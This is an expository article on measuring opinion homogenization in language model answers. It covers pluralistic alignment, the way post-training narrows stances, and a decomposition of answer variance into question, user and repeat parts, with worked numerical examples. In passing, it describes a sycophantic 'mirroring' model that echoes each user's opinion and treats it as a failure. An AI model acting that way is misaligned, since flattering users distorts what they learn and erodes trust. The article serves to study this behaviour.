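# Measuring opinion homogenization by language models within questions and across users

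## What opinion homogenization is and what pluralistic alignment asks of a model

Opinion homogenization is a narrowing of the range of views expressed on a question. It can occur in the answers of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and in the opinions of people who consult one. Pluralistic alignment is research on how an AI model should behave when the people it serves hold different values.

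Opinion homogenization and pluralistic alignment both concern contested questions, which have no settled factual answer and on which informed, reasonable people disagree because of their values or judgment. For example, whether a city should expand its car-free streets is contested because residents weigh quiet and safety against access and trade differently, but how many kilometres of street it has already closed to cars is a fact anyone can look up. An answer's stance is the position it expresses on a question.

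Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. They call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from all backgrounds would agree with it. They call it merely reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree. Their second category is somewhat wider than the contested questions above, because it includes factual questions that better data would settle, such as whether closing a street reduces trade at nearby shops. The distinction also shows that agreement is not in itself a defect. If nearly everyone thinks gratuitous cruelty is wrong, a model that always gives that answer omits no widely held view.

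### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, so the same question can get different answers. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, therefore treat a model as a rule that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over whole responses. If 95% of the probability for a question about car-free streets falls on responses that favour expanding them, almost everyone who asks will read a case for expansion, although the opposite answer remains possible.

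The prompt usually contains more than the latest question. It can include the conversation so far, what the user has said about themselves, and what the product has stored from earlier sessions. The user context is all of this plus the language the user writes in. A different user context can produce a different distribution of answers. The default answer is the one a model gives with no user context and no requested perspective.

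The probabilities come first from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. Sorensen and colleagues argue that this stage tends to preserve the proportions of views, because if a certain share of internet authors answer a question one way, the model predicts best by giving that answer the same share of probability. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) are more pessimistic about this stage in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*. They argue that next-token prediction favours likely continuations and smooths over outliers, and that the text overrepresents English speakers and the well-off. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because pretraining penalises a model for misjudging how often a rare view appears in the text, but the people who wrote the text are not a representative sample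 of humanity.

Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and tends to give answers people prefer. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns from their choices to give each answer a numerical reward. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher rewards, while keeping it close to its starting point.

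Some narrowing is the whole purpose of this, since nobody wants a useless or dangerous answer to turn up one time in twenty. The trouble is that the same pressure bears on legitimate minority views. Dierking and colleagues set out the standard result for reward training. For two possible answers A and B, the ideal outcome is

P(A) / P(B) = (P₀(A) / P₀(B)) × exp(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

where P₀ is the probability before training, r is the reward, and β measures how loosely training ties the model to its starting point. Suppose a model begins evenly split on car-free streets, and 55% of raters prefer the answer in favour. In the usual kind of reward model the gap in reward is the logarithm of the raters' odds, so the odds after training are 55/45 raised to the power β. With β at 1 the model argues for expansion 55% of the time. With β at 10 it does so about 88% of the time, and with β at 25 more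 than 99%. These are invented figures, but they show how a slim majority among raters can become near-unanimity in the answers.

Post-training can reduce the variety of a model's answers in other ways. Raters tend to prefer answers that are already likely under the pretrained model, even when the alternatives are equally correct. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), even a perfect estimate of their preferences can therefore preserve a bias toward conventional answers. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that the more closely a model fits its post-training data, the less its answers vary in meaning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed Olmo 3, a family of models with public training data, through each stage and found that the point at which variety fell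 depended on what the data contained. It also found that the finished models often used varied vocabulary to express the same content, so varied wording may not indicate varied opinions.

Concentration is not inevitable, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also reports cases in which a model's output was more diverse than its target. In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) found that pretrained models match human distributions and take on other perspectives better, but follow instructions poorly, so going back to them is not much of a remedy.

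### Why the same view for everyone might matter

When a chatbot gives every user the same opinion, nobody can see that others got the same reply, because it answers each person's question privately. A newspaper columnist also gives every reader the same opinion, but readers know whose opinion it is, they chose the newspaper, and they can easily find a rival columnist.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, notes that Claude talks with many people at once, so nudging them toward its own views could have "an outsized effect on society" compared with one individual doing the same. It recommends imagining a thousand different users sending the same message, which makes a reply more like a policy than a single choice. It lists "a homogenization of views" among the outcomes to avoid and asks Claude, by default, not to share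 its personal opinions on topics such as abortion.

Such reticence removes the most obvious way of pushing everyone in one direction, but probably not every way. Dierking and colleagues point out that a default can also appear in framing, for instance in which views an answer mentions. A model that never states an opinion could still frame an issue identically for everyone.

Sourati and colleagues make the broadest case for concern, in a review that draws on linguistics, psychology and computer science. They argue that language models narrow language, perspective and reasoning together. Writing done with a model loses some of the marks of its writer's region, culture and personality. Models lean toward mainstream Western opinion, and when asked to speak for a particular group, they often produce its average member or a stereotype. The success of explicit step-by-step reasoning may also crowd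 out more intuitive or associative styles. Sourati and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which people adopt the phrasing and framing of model text, while developers increasingly train new models on text that older ones generated. In their view, this threatens the ability of groups to solve problems and adapt, which depends on members who think differently. However, much of their evidence concerns style and brainstorming, and they say the long-term effects on users remain an open question that lacks studies following people over time.

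### Three things that can become alike

Opinion homogenization can occur in three separate places: the answers of one model, the answers of different models compared with each other, and the views of people. These are easy to confuse. A chatbot that keeps saying the same thing does not by itself show that people are starting to think the same thing.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, distinguish the first two, using "intra-model repetition" for one model repeatedly producing similar responses and "inter-model homogeneity" for different models producing similar responses. The second concerns them more, because a person who consults several models for variety may not find any. Their prompts were open-ended requests like those people actually send, many of them creative, such as writing a metaphor about time. If a model keeps comparing time to a river, that doesn't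 show that it also keeps taking the same side on a policy question such as car-free streets.

Researchers dispute the interpretation even for metaphors. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that homogeneity is a comparative property, so a similarity score means little without a baseline. Two replies to the same prompt share a topic and usually a format, so they will look alike when compared with replies to unrelated prompts. A fairer baseline is replies to the same prompt that express different ideas, and ideally replies written by people. Schaeffer and colleagues still find some excess similarity under their stricter baseline, but they conclude that the published evidence does not establish the effect and leave open whether it is real.

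Convergence among people doesn't follow from either of the other two kinds, so only observations of people can show it. One company's model might give everyone the same stance while a competitor's gives everyone the opposite, or all the models might agree and their users ignore them. A sycophantic model, which shifts its answers toward what each user already believes, would give very different answers to different people and might leave them as divided as before.

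### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues show that it is ambiguous to ask for more variety, the obvious remedy when a model gives everyone one view. They define three kinds of pluralism that a model might have. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate all three kinds with the question of car-free streets, on which they imagine three positions: expand car-free streets broadly, expand them with exemptions, or keep current access for cars.

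Under Overton pluralism, one answer sets out the whole range of reasonable views. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. The model's output should contain all of W(x), the set of reasonable answers to a question x, and nothing else. A resident who asks about car-free streets would read about all three positions. Because the variety lies within a single answer, a thousand residents could receive the same text and the model would still satisfy the definition. Deciding what counts as reasonable is hard, and a poorly chosen range can produce false balance.

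Under distributional pluralism, a model should be as likely to give each response as a chosen population is. If 50% of residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the model should argue for the three positions in those proportions when asked repeatedly. Any one answer can be entirely one-sided, so a resident who asks once gets a single view at random. This suits a researcher who wants a model to stand in for survey respondents, but it works rather badly for a customer-service desk. The developer also has to choose a population, and there is no obvious choice for a general-purpose chatbot. Unless the developer first rules out harmful opinions, the model will reproduce them as often as people hold them.

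Steerable pluralism concerns how a model's answers vary across perspectives, and therefore across users when their contexts supply different ones. The model should faithfully adopt a perspective when someone asks for it or the situation calls for it. For example, if a user tells the model to put access for people with limited mobility first, it should reason about car-free streets from that priority. It may give the same answer every time, as long as the answer represents the perspective faithfully. An answer that changes with the perspective but caricatures it does not meet this standard. Developers must also decide which perspectives to allow.

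Dierking and colleagues distinguish a model's default answers from its ability to take on other perspectives when told to. They call the concentration of default answers on one perspective "default collapse" and a decline in that ability "steerability loss". Either can occur without the other. For example, an assistant might suggest a recipe with meat or dairy to a stranger but still switch properly on learning that the user is vegan.

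Researchers disagree about whether personalization counts as pluralistic alignment. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts adapting to one user's values as steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani treat personalization as a related but separate subject, arguing that predicting one person's preferences does not show that a system represents disagreement in a population. Their caution seems right for measurement, since a model's answers change with the user both when it adapts faithfully and when it is sycophantic.

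Sorensen and colleagues note that two of these aims, Overton pluralism and distributional pluralism, may conflict. In the streets example, a model that lists all three positions in every answer cannot also argue for a single position each time, in the proportions 50, 30 and 20. Little variation between answers is therefore a fault under distributional pluralism but acceptable under Overton pluralism.

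### What a pooled score can hide

Anyone measuring opinion homogenization needs to determine whether the model gives nearly everyone the same view on a contested question, and whether a pooled diversity score, computed over all its answers together, could mask this.

A model might tell every resident yes on car-free streets, no on a congestion charge, and "only with exemptions" on limits to holiday lets. Pooled together, these answers cover the full range of stances, so their diversity score looks good, even though every resident got the same answer to each question. Simple arithmetic can show that all the variation is between questions and none is within them.

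Pooling over people can mislead in a similar way. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two equally large groups, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps these two figures gets both groups badly wrong but still exactly matches the combined population, which is split evenly between the two options.

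## Splitting the variation into questions, users and repeated answers

The law of total variance, a standard result in probability theory, can reveal when a pooled score is misleading. Variance is the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean. If the numbers fall into groups, their variance equals the variance of the group means plus the average variance inside the groups. Measuring opinion homogenization requires applying the law twice, first to answers grouped by question and then, within each question, to answers grouped by user.

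Let Y be the stance of an answer as a number, Q the question, and U the user who asked it. Then

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | Q]) + E[Var(E[Y | Q, U] | Q)] + E[Var(Y | Q, U)]

where E stands for an average and the vertical bar means "given". From left to right, the terms on the right-hand side are:

- Between-question variation. Take the model's average stance on each question and compute how widely those averages spread.
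- Across-user variation. Within one question, take the average stance each user would get by asking many times, compute how widely those averages spread, and average the result over questions.
- Repeat variation. Hold the question and the user context fixed, and compute how much the answer changes from one attempt to the next.

Across-user and repeat variation together make up within-question variation. The pooled variance is the sum of all three terms.

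The formula is easiest to interpret when every user asks every question equally often, which doesn't happen in real chat logs. If mostly shopkeepers ask about car-free streets and mostly tenants ask about holiday lets, a difference in how the model treats shopkeepers and tenants will show up as a difference between questions. A designed test in which the same users ask every question avoids this problem.

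### Four imaginary models

Suppose four models take a test with an even number of questions. Each answer scores +1 if it argues for one side and −1 if it argues for the other.

The fixed-view model gives every user the same opinion each time a question is asked, and that opinion is +1 on half the questions and −1 on the other half. The mirroring model answers two users who disagree on every question, and it gives the opinion of whichever one is asking. The coin-flipping model picks a side at random for each answer. The both-sides model presents the case for each side in every answer, so it always scores 0.

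| Model | Between questions | Across users | Repeat | Pooled variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-view | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mirroring | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin-flipping | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both-sides | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fixed-view, mirroring and coin-flipping models have the same pooled variance, the largest possible on this scale, but only the fixed-view model homogenizes opinion in the sense that worries people. If a thousand residents ask it about car-free streets, they all read the same case. If they ask the coin-flipping model, about five hundred read each case, and which case a resident reads does not depend on who they are.

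Within-question variation is the measure to use when the concern is that everyone hears the same view. Across-user variation measures only whether the view someone hears depends on who they are.

High across-user variation or high repeat variation is not necessarily good. In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, a framework for deciding when varied output is desirable, Dhingra (2026) argues that in open-ended conversation different users should get different responses, while any one user should get consistent ones. That means high across-user variation and low repeat variation. The mirroring model fits this description perfectly, but it is purely sycophantic, which Dhingra also counts as a failure.

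The both-sides model has the opposite problem. It scores zero on everything, yet its answers may be the most balanced of the four, and under Overton pluralism it could be the best model. Dhingra distinguishes variety across repeated responses from several perspectives within one response, and reports that current models tend to give several perspectives within a response rather than vary across responses. A variance computed on one number per answer doesn't measure the range of views within an answer. It also can't distinguish a careful account of two positions from a noncommittal paragraph if both are scored at the midpoint.

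Refusals need separate treatment because coding them as 0 would make a model that always declines to answer look perfectly stable and perfectly balanced, when it actually has no stance. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures how much models' answers to survey-type questions vary. It sensibly records the variation as undefined instead of zero when a model gives fewer than two valid responses to a question.

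### A mixed case

Real models will combine these behaviors. In an example with two yes-or-no questions and two users, A and B, yes counts as 1 and no as 0, so the largest possible variance is 0.25, a quarter of what it was with +1 and −1. The table gives invented chances of a "yes", first in the model's answers to A and B, and then in the answers A and B would give for themselves if asked on many occasions.

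| Chance of "yes" | Question 1, user A | Question 1, user B | Question 2, user A | Question 2, user B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| People's own answers | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The model's average over all four cells is 0.5. A yes-or-no answer with chance p of being yes has variance p(1 − p), so the pooled variance is 0.25. The model's average is 0.8 on question 1 and 0.2 on question 2. Each is 0.3 from the overall average, so the between-question part is 0.3², or 0.09. Within each question, the two users' averages are each 0.1 from the question's average, so the across-user part is 0.1², or 0.01. The repeat part is the average of p(1 − p) over the four cells, (0.09 + 0.21 + 0.21 + 0.09) / 4, or 0.15. The three parts add up to the pooled variance of 0.25.

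People's own answers also average 0.5, so their pooled variance is also 0.25. But their question averages are 0.6 and 0.4, so the between-question part is only 0.01. A and B are each 0.3 from the average on question 1 and 0.2 from it on question 2, so the across-user part is (0.09 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.065. The repeat part is (0.09 + 0.21 + 0.16 + 0.24) / 4 = 0.175.

The pooled score is therefore the same for the model and the people. When the variation is split, differences between questions account for 36% of the total for the model and 4% for the people, while differences across users account for 4% for the model and 26% for the people. Within-question variation is 0.16 for the model, two-thirds of the 0.24 for the people, and most of the model's within-question variation is due to chance.

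Even a perfect match on all three parts would not rule out the kind of swap that Wu and Bodhwani describe, where A gets B's views and B gets A's. Detecting such a swap requires a person-by-person comparison.

### Rewording a question

Suppose question 2 asks whether the city should allow unlimited holiday lets, and the model answers yes 30% of the time to A and 10% of the time to B. If the question instead asked whether the city should limit holiday lets, and the model's opinion had not changed, it would answer yes 70% of the time to A and 90% of the time to B.

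The model's average on question 2 is now 0.8, the same as on question 1. Between-question variation falls from 0.09 to zero, which lowers the pooled variance from 0.25 to 0.16, while within-question variation stays at 0.16. Nobody's access to any opinion has changed, but judged by pooled variance, the model would seem to have lost more than a third of its diversity.

The between-question part therefore depends on an arbitrary choice about which side of each issue counts as "yes". A test designer could inflate it by wording half the questions in each direction, or deflate it by wording them all so that the model agrees. Orienting every question along a common axis, such as more or less regulation, would make the between-question part measure how much the model's politics vary from issue to issue. It still wouldn't measure how many views people hear on any one issue.

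Reversal is an idealized case because it assumes that the model's opinion stays the same under the new wording. Often it doesn't, and wording then becomes another source of variation. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* measures this variation separately. For each model and question, it computes one standard deviation (the square root of the variance) over 10 runs of the same prompt, and another over 30 versions of the prompt that combine three tones with ten persona wordings, with the model's randomness set to its minimum. A third standard deviation measures how much average answers differ between models. Separating the three is useful, although they do not add up to a total.

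Wording matters for users because they phrase their questions differently. If A asks curtly and B asks politely, and the model responds to the tone, the difference will appear as variation across users even though the model isn't responding to who A and B are. A test can prevent this by giving every user the same set of wordings and treating wording as a fourth factor in the split. Averaging over wordings takes less work, but it leaves the wording effect in the variation among repeated answers.

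### The same split in bits

Variance needs stances that sit on a scale. Many contested questions have answers that don't, such as "expand car-free streets", "expand them with exemptions" and "keep access for cars", where a scorer may not want to decide which position is in the middle. Shannon entropy handles unordered categories. For categories with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

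in bits. An even split between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90–10 split has 0.469 bits, and a certain answer has none.

Entropy splits in the same way as variance:

H(Y) = I(Y; Q) + I(Y; U | Q) + H(Y | Q, U)

The mutual information between answer and question, I(Y; Q), is how much knowing the question reduces uncertainty about the answer. I(Y; U | Q) is the further reduction from learning which user asked. H(Y | Q, U) is the uncertainty that remains when both are known, and measuring it requires repeated answers for the same user and question.

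In the mixed case, the model's answers have a total entropy of 1 bit. Given the question, they split 80–20 one way or the other, which has an entropy of 0.722 bits, so the question accounts for the remaining 0.278. The average entropy within the four cells is 0.675 bits, which is the variation between repeated answers, and the difference between 0.722 and 0.675 leaves 0.047 for users. For the people, the same steps give 0.029 bits for the question, 0.210 for users and 0.761 for repeated answers.

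| | Model, variance | People, variance | Model, bits | People, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between questions | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.278 | 0.029 |
| Across users | 0.01 | 0.065 | 0.047 | 0.210 |
| Repeat | 0.15 | 0.175 | 0.675 | 0.761 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

The same parts are large in both versions, but their shares differ. Between-question variation is 36% of the model's variance and 28% of its entropy, so a share of variance from one study can't be compared with a share of entropy from another. Entropy also treats every pair of different categories as equally far apart. A model that alternates between "expand" and "expand with exemptions" gets the same score as one that alternates between "expand" and "keep access for cars". Entropy therefore loses information on an ordered scale, where variance is the better choice.

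### When everyone sends the same prompt

If two people send a model exactly the same text, and the model has no other information about them, it computes the same distribution of answers for both. The true across-user variation is therefore zero for any model. The two people may still get opposite answers, but only by chance.

A common way to test chatbots is to send one question with no user context a hundred times and call each reply a simulated user. This measures how much the default answer varies across repeats, and if all hundred replies take the same side, it is evidence that people whose prompts include no user context get one view. But it can't show whether the model adapts to different users, because the prompts are identical. Measuring variation across users requires at least two user contexts and several answers under each.

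The confusion is natural because users hardly ever ask the same thing twice. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, interviewed 13 researchers who work with language models and found that they separated two kinds of diversity. One was how much outputs vary for the same input, and the other was whether the differences they saw after changing a prompt were meaningful or noise. One participant complained that a single output from one model could equally have come from another. A resident comparing replies with a neighbour is in a worse position, because they have only one reply each and cannot tell whether the model treated them differently or the replies differed by chance.

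In a live product, the same visible text may reach the model as different prompts. The company can add a stored memory, a location or a system instruction that the user never sees, or route two people to different versions of the model. An outside tester who holds only the visible text fixed will count the effects of these differences as repeat variation, or as across-user variation if they vary by account.

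### Too few repeats

So far we have assumed that the chances of a "yes" are known. In practice, a tester estimates each one from a handful of answers, and noise in these estimates makes users look more different than they are.

In the mixed case, the model gives five answers per cell, where a cell is one question asked by one user. The true variance of a single answer averages 0.15, so the average of five answers has a noise variance of 0.15 / 5, or 0.03. With two users, half of that noise variance shifts their shared average, and the other half adds to the variance between them. The expected across-user estimate is therefore 0.01 + 0.015, or 0.025, which makes the model appear to distinguish between users two and a half times as much as the true variance of 0.01 implies.

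The surplus comes partly from the repeat part, whose expected value is 0.12 instead of 0.15 because five answers lie closer to their own mean than to the true mean. The between-question part also rises a little, to 0.0975. The distortion is slightly worse in bits, where the expected across-user part with five answers per cell is about 0.13 instead of the true 0.047.

The variance version has a simple correction, which is standard in the analysis of variance:

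corrected across-user part = V − ((m − 1) / m) × S / n

Here m is the number of users and n is the number of answers per cell. V is the observed variance of the users' averages within a question, calculated by dividing by m and then averaged over questions. S is the average variance of the repeated answers within a cell, calculated by dividing by n − 1 instead of n to remove its downward bias. In the example, V is expected to be 0.025 and S to be 0.15, so the correction subtracts half of 0.03 from V and recovers 0.01. If A and B represent a larger population of users, V should be calculated by dividing by m − 1, and the factor (m − 1) / m drops out.

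The corrected value for an individual question can be slightly negative because the correction is right only on average. Keeping these negative values is better when averaging over questions, since replacing them with zeros would bring back some of the upward bias.

Collecting more answers per cell reduces the surplus. With 16 answers per cell, the surplus in the example is still about 0.005, half the size of the true effect, and with 100 it is below 0.001. Adding users does not reduce it, since with a hundred similar users and five answers each, nearly all of the 0.03 ends up in the across-user part because hardly any of it cancels out in a shared average.

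With one answer per user, S cannot be calculated, so no correction is possible. The tester can still estimate the total variation within a question, but not how much of it is systematic. Most opinion surveys of people have this limitation because they ask each respondent each question only once.

When a measure has no simple formula for correcting for sampling variation, an experiment can estimate that variation. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) collected answers from seven chat models to 100 open-ended questions taken from real user queries, and compared the range of opinions under different prompting set-ups. To measure the effect of sampling alone, Yao randomly split the answers from a single set-up into halves and compared them. About 30% of the opinion clusters in one half had no close match in the other, although both halves came from the same model under the same conditions. Yao subtracted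 this baseline from every later comparison.

The same method works for users. A researcher can divide one user's repeated answers at random between two pretend users, compute the difference between them, and use it as the zero point. The pretend groups should be as large as the real ones, because smaller samples produce larger differences by chance.

### Earlier splits of the same kind

Ecologists faced the same problem decades before chatbots existed. In a primer on their method, Schaeffer and colleagues describe two forests with the same 50 species. Every small plot in forest A contains all 50, while each plot in forest B contains only one, which differs between plots. Counting the species in each whole forest does not distinguish the two. Ecologists therefore report alpha diversity (the average within a plot), beta diversity (the difference between plots) and gamma diversity (the diversity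 of all plots pooled). If each question is treated as a plot, the fixed-view model resembles forest B, because its answers vary between questions but not within them.

Rao's quadratic entropy, or Rao's Q, is one measure that ecologists use for all three. It is the average dissimilarity of two items drawn at random from a set. If the dissimilarity of two stances is half their squared difference, Rao's Q is the variance. It also works for whole texts, given a way to score how dissimilar two texts are, such as the distance between numerical representations of their meaning. Under the right conventions, gamma then equals alpha plus beta exactly, which is the law of total variance again.

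Schaeffer and colleagues applied it by treating each language model as a plot. For metaphors on 12 topics by 15 models, average diversity within a model (alpha) was about 0.191 and pooled diversity was about 0.341. The difference, about 0.150 or 44% of the total, is the diversity between models. Their graph shows a different beta value, 0.184, which compares only the directions in which the models' average texts point and does not add up with alpha to the pooled figure. Their two other measures, which count how many independent directions the texts spread in, do not add up either. Readers who see "beta diversity" in a paper on language models need to check which groups and which convention it refers to.

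#### Per-input and across-input diversity

In language-model research the best-known precedent is from 2023. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, took a model with 7 billion parameters and compared a version with only supervised fine-tuning to one that also had reinforcement learning from human feedback. The task was to summarize Reddit posts. For each of 500 posts, they drew 16 summaries. If D is any measure of the diversity of a set, their two quantities were

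per-input diversity = the average over posts of D(the 16 summaries of that post)

across-input diversity = D(the set containing one summary of each post)

Reinforcement learning substantially reduced per-input diversity in both the word sequences and the meaning of the summaries. It reduced across-input diversity much less. One would expect this if the training mostly narrowed what a model writes for a given prompt, while different prompts still led to different texts. A third measure, which counts how often sentences from two summaries contradict or imply each other, showed no meaningful difference in either per-input or across-input diversity.

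Per-input diversity corresponds to repeat variation, since there were no users. Across-input diversity estimates the pooled total, not between-question variation as its name suggests, because a set with one answer per question contains both the differences between questions and the randomness in drawing each answer. The coin-flipping model would therefore have maximum across-input diversity, even though its average stance is the same on every question.

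Summaries of Reddit posts are also quite different from opinions. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in initial experiments that applied the same measures to a model that follows general instructions. They suspected that the measures work poorly on long answers.

Karouzos and colleagues measured per-input diversity in Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, again with 16 answers per prompt. They used one of the tasks, PRISM, to test whether a model imposes a single perspective on contested topics. In the line of models trained to reason step by step, diversity of meaning on PRISM fell by 78% from the pretrained model, compared with an average fall of 62% over all tasks after the first stage of post-training. Yet these models' answers to the same PRISM prompt contradicted each other more often than they agreed. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected several real stances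 or incoherence. In the line trained to answer directly, contradictions no longer outnumbered agreements. A large fall in the diversity of texts is therefore weak evidence about stances, which need to be scored directly.

#### The Vendi and Conditional Vendi scores

The Vendi score measures diversity as an effective number of distinct outputs. Its calculation uses a table of similarities between every pair of outputs, where 1 means identical, divided by the number of outputs. The score is the exponential of the entropy of this table's eigenvalues, which summarize how the outputs cluster. Ten identical outputs score 1, and ten completely dissimilar ones score 10.

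When the Vendi score is applied to answers from many prompts, it mixes variety caused by differences between the prompts with variety in the answers to similar prompts. *Conditional Vendi Score* (Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two sets of generated pictures of dogs and birds. In the first set, similar prompts produced many different breeds. In the second, prompts describing different scenes kept producing the same dog and the same bird. The ordinary Vendi score rated the second set as more diverse.

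Their remedy uses a second table, of similarities between the prompts, to split the entropy of the outputs into a part that goes with the prompts and a part that remains given the prompts. Because the Vendi score is an exponential, the sum turns into a product:

Vendi = Conditional Vendi × Information Vendi

Conditional Vendi is the diversity that comes from the model, and it correctly prefers the many breeds.

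The mixed case shows how this relates to the split in bits. If two answers count as similar only when both are yes or both are no, and two prompts count as similar only when they contain the same question, the model has a Vendi score of 2. This is the product of 1.65 effective answers per question and a factor of 1.21 from the questions. For the people, the factors are 1.96 and 1.02.

Conditional Vendi usefully doesn't require repeated answers to the same prompt, because it can use information from similar prompts. This can cause problems with contested questions. If the questions are all quite unlike each other and each has one answer, there are no similar prompts to use, and the score is close to 1 for any model. If the questions are similar, the similarity may mislead. "Should the city limit holiday lets?" and "Should the city allow unlimited holiday lets?" share most of their words, so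 a model that consistently answers in favour of limits could appear inconsistent. Asking each question repeatedly is safer. The score also doesn't separate out variation between users, although one could add this by conditioning on the question first and then on the question and user together. It needs a great many samples, but Jalali and colleagues offer an approximate version and a related score that need fewer.

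#### A variance split for creative tasks

The closest published relative of the three-part split for language models comes from research on creativity. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle. They wrote the request in 10 ways and collected 100 responses for each combination of model and wording, 12,000 in all. They then fitted

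score = overall average + model effect + prompt effect + model-by-prompt interaction + remainder

and estimated the variance of each piece. The interaction covers cases where a wording helps one model more than another. The remainder is repeat variation.

The same responses gave very different splits depending on the measure. The choice of model accounted for 41% of the variance in originality, which an automated system scored from 1 to 5. The prompt accounted for 36%, the interaction between model and prompt for 12%, and repeats for 11%. For the number of ideas in a response, the model accounted for 51%, the prompt for only 4%, and repeats for 34%.

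The 36% reflects differences in wording and framing rather than differences between questions. All 10 prompts ask the same question, in versions that range from one with spelling mistakes to one that tells the model it is the most creative person on the planet. The variation is also in originality scores, not content. Two responses with entirely different ideas count as identical if their scores match, so low variation across repeated answers does not mean that a model repeated its ideas.

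The design transfers well all the same. Put questions in place of prompts and users in place of models, score stance, and the equation becomes

stance = overall average + question effect + user effect + user-by-question interaction + remainder

Across-user variation is the sum of the user effect, which is a user's tendency to get more "yes" answers on every question, and the interaction, which is a tendency to get them on particular questions. This finer split again depends on wording. In the mixed case, A gets more "yes" answers than B on both questions, so all of the across-user 0.01 is a user effect. Reversing question 2 keeps the total at 0.01 but makes all of it interaction, because A then gets more "yes" answers than B on one question and fewer on the other.

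### The split with real respondents

The people in the mixed case were invented, and repeat variation made up a high share, 73%, of their within-question variation. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, estimated the share for real people from a dataset in which about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart. After subtracting the average answer to each question, they found that 61.2% of the remaining variance was stable and 38.8% was not, across 49 questions, some of them about support for policies. Some people can really change their minds in four weeks, so even 38.8% may overstate how randomly people answer.

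Of the 61.2%, only 6.4 points came from some people giving higher answers in general. The other 54.8 points came from interaction, meaning that the differences between people changed from question to question. If this holds for contested questions, we will not learn most of what distinguishes someone's views from knowing that they tend to agree with things, or even that they are broadly progressive.

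The variation splits differently when language models play the part of survey respondents. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) described 14,000 respondents to a European survey from 28 countries to a model, using attributes such as country and personal values, and had the model answer 15 attitude questions as each person. The attributes explained 19% of the variance in people's real answers. In the models' answers, they explained an amount of variance equal to 62% of the human total for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% for GPT-5-mini. Running the same description again added only 12% of the variation that the attributes leave unexplained among people.

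These figures show that variation across users can be too large. A model can exaggerate the differences between people with different profiles while giving nearly the same answers for everyone who shares a profile. Whether its answers then look too varied or too uniform depends on whether the test defines a "user" as a profile or an individual. Because these models were imitating users rather than advising them, the figures don't show what a chatbot tells such people when they ask for its opinion.

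The total amount of variation can be about right while its distribution over people is wrong. Ahn and colleagues fine-tuned a model on people's earlier survey answers, which increased the spread of its predictions for a typical question from 63% to 93% of the spread of the human answers. But the predictions tracked the stable, question-specific differences between people less well. The variance they recovered from these differences fell from 4.3 percentage points to 1.7, out of an estimated 48 that a perfect predictor could have recovered.

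## Choosing contested questions and a human comparison

Splitting up the variation in a model's answers reveals opinion homogenization only on questions where reasonable people differ. If a tester asks a model for the capital of France a thousand times, within-question variation should be zero, and any variation means some answers were wrong. Even on contested questions, low within-question variation is hard to interpret without knowing how much people's own answers vary.

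### Where answers should agree

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Output Homogenization is Task Dependent*, sort chatbot requests into eight categories by the ways good answers may differ.

| Category | Example | What may vary |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
| Several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | Which correct answer |
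| Random generation | Roll a six-sided die | The outcome |
| Problem with one checkable solution | How many divisors 196 has | The method |
| Problem with many solutions | Design a comfortable room that uses little energy | The solution |
| Encyclopedia inquiry | Why Isaac Newton is famous | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell a riddle | The creative elements |
| Advice or opinions | A good Mother's Day gift | The view |

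They count two answers as different only if they differ in the way that matters for the category. Two answers to the divisor question can differ in method even if both arrive at nine, while two paraphrases of one gift idea count as the same answer. General measures, such as how many words two texts share, don't capture these distinctions. Getting the category wrong also causes problems, because a model that treats a history question like a request for a story may misrepresent events to add variety.

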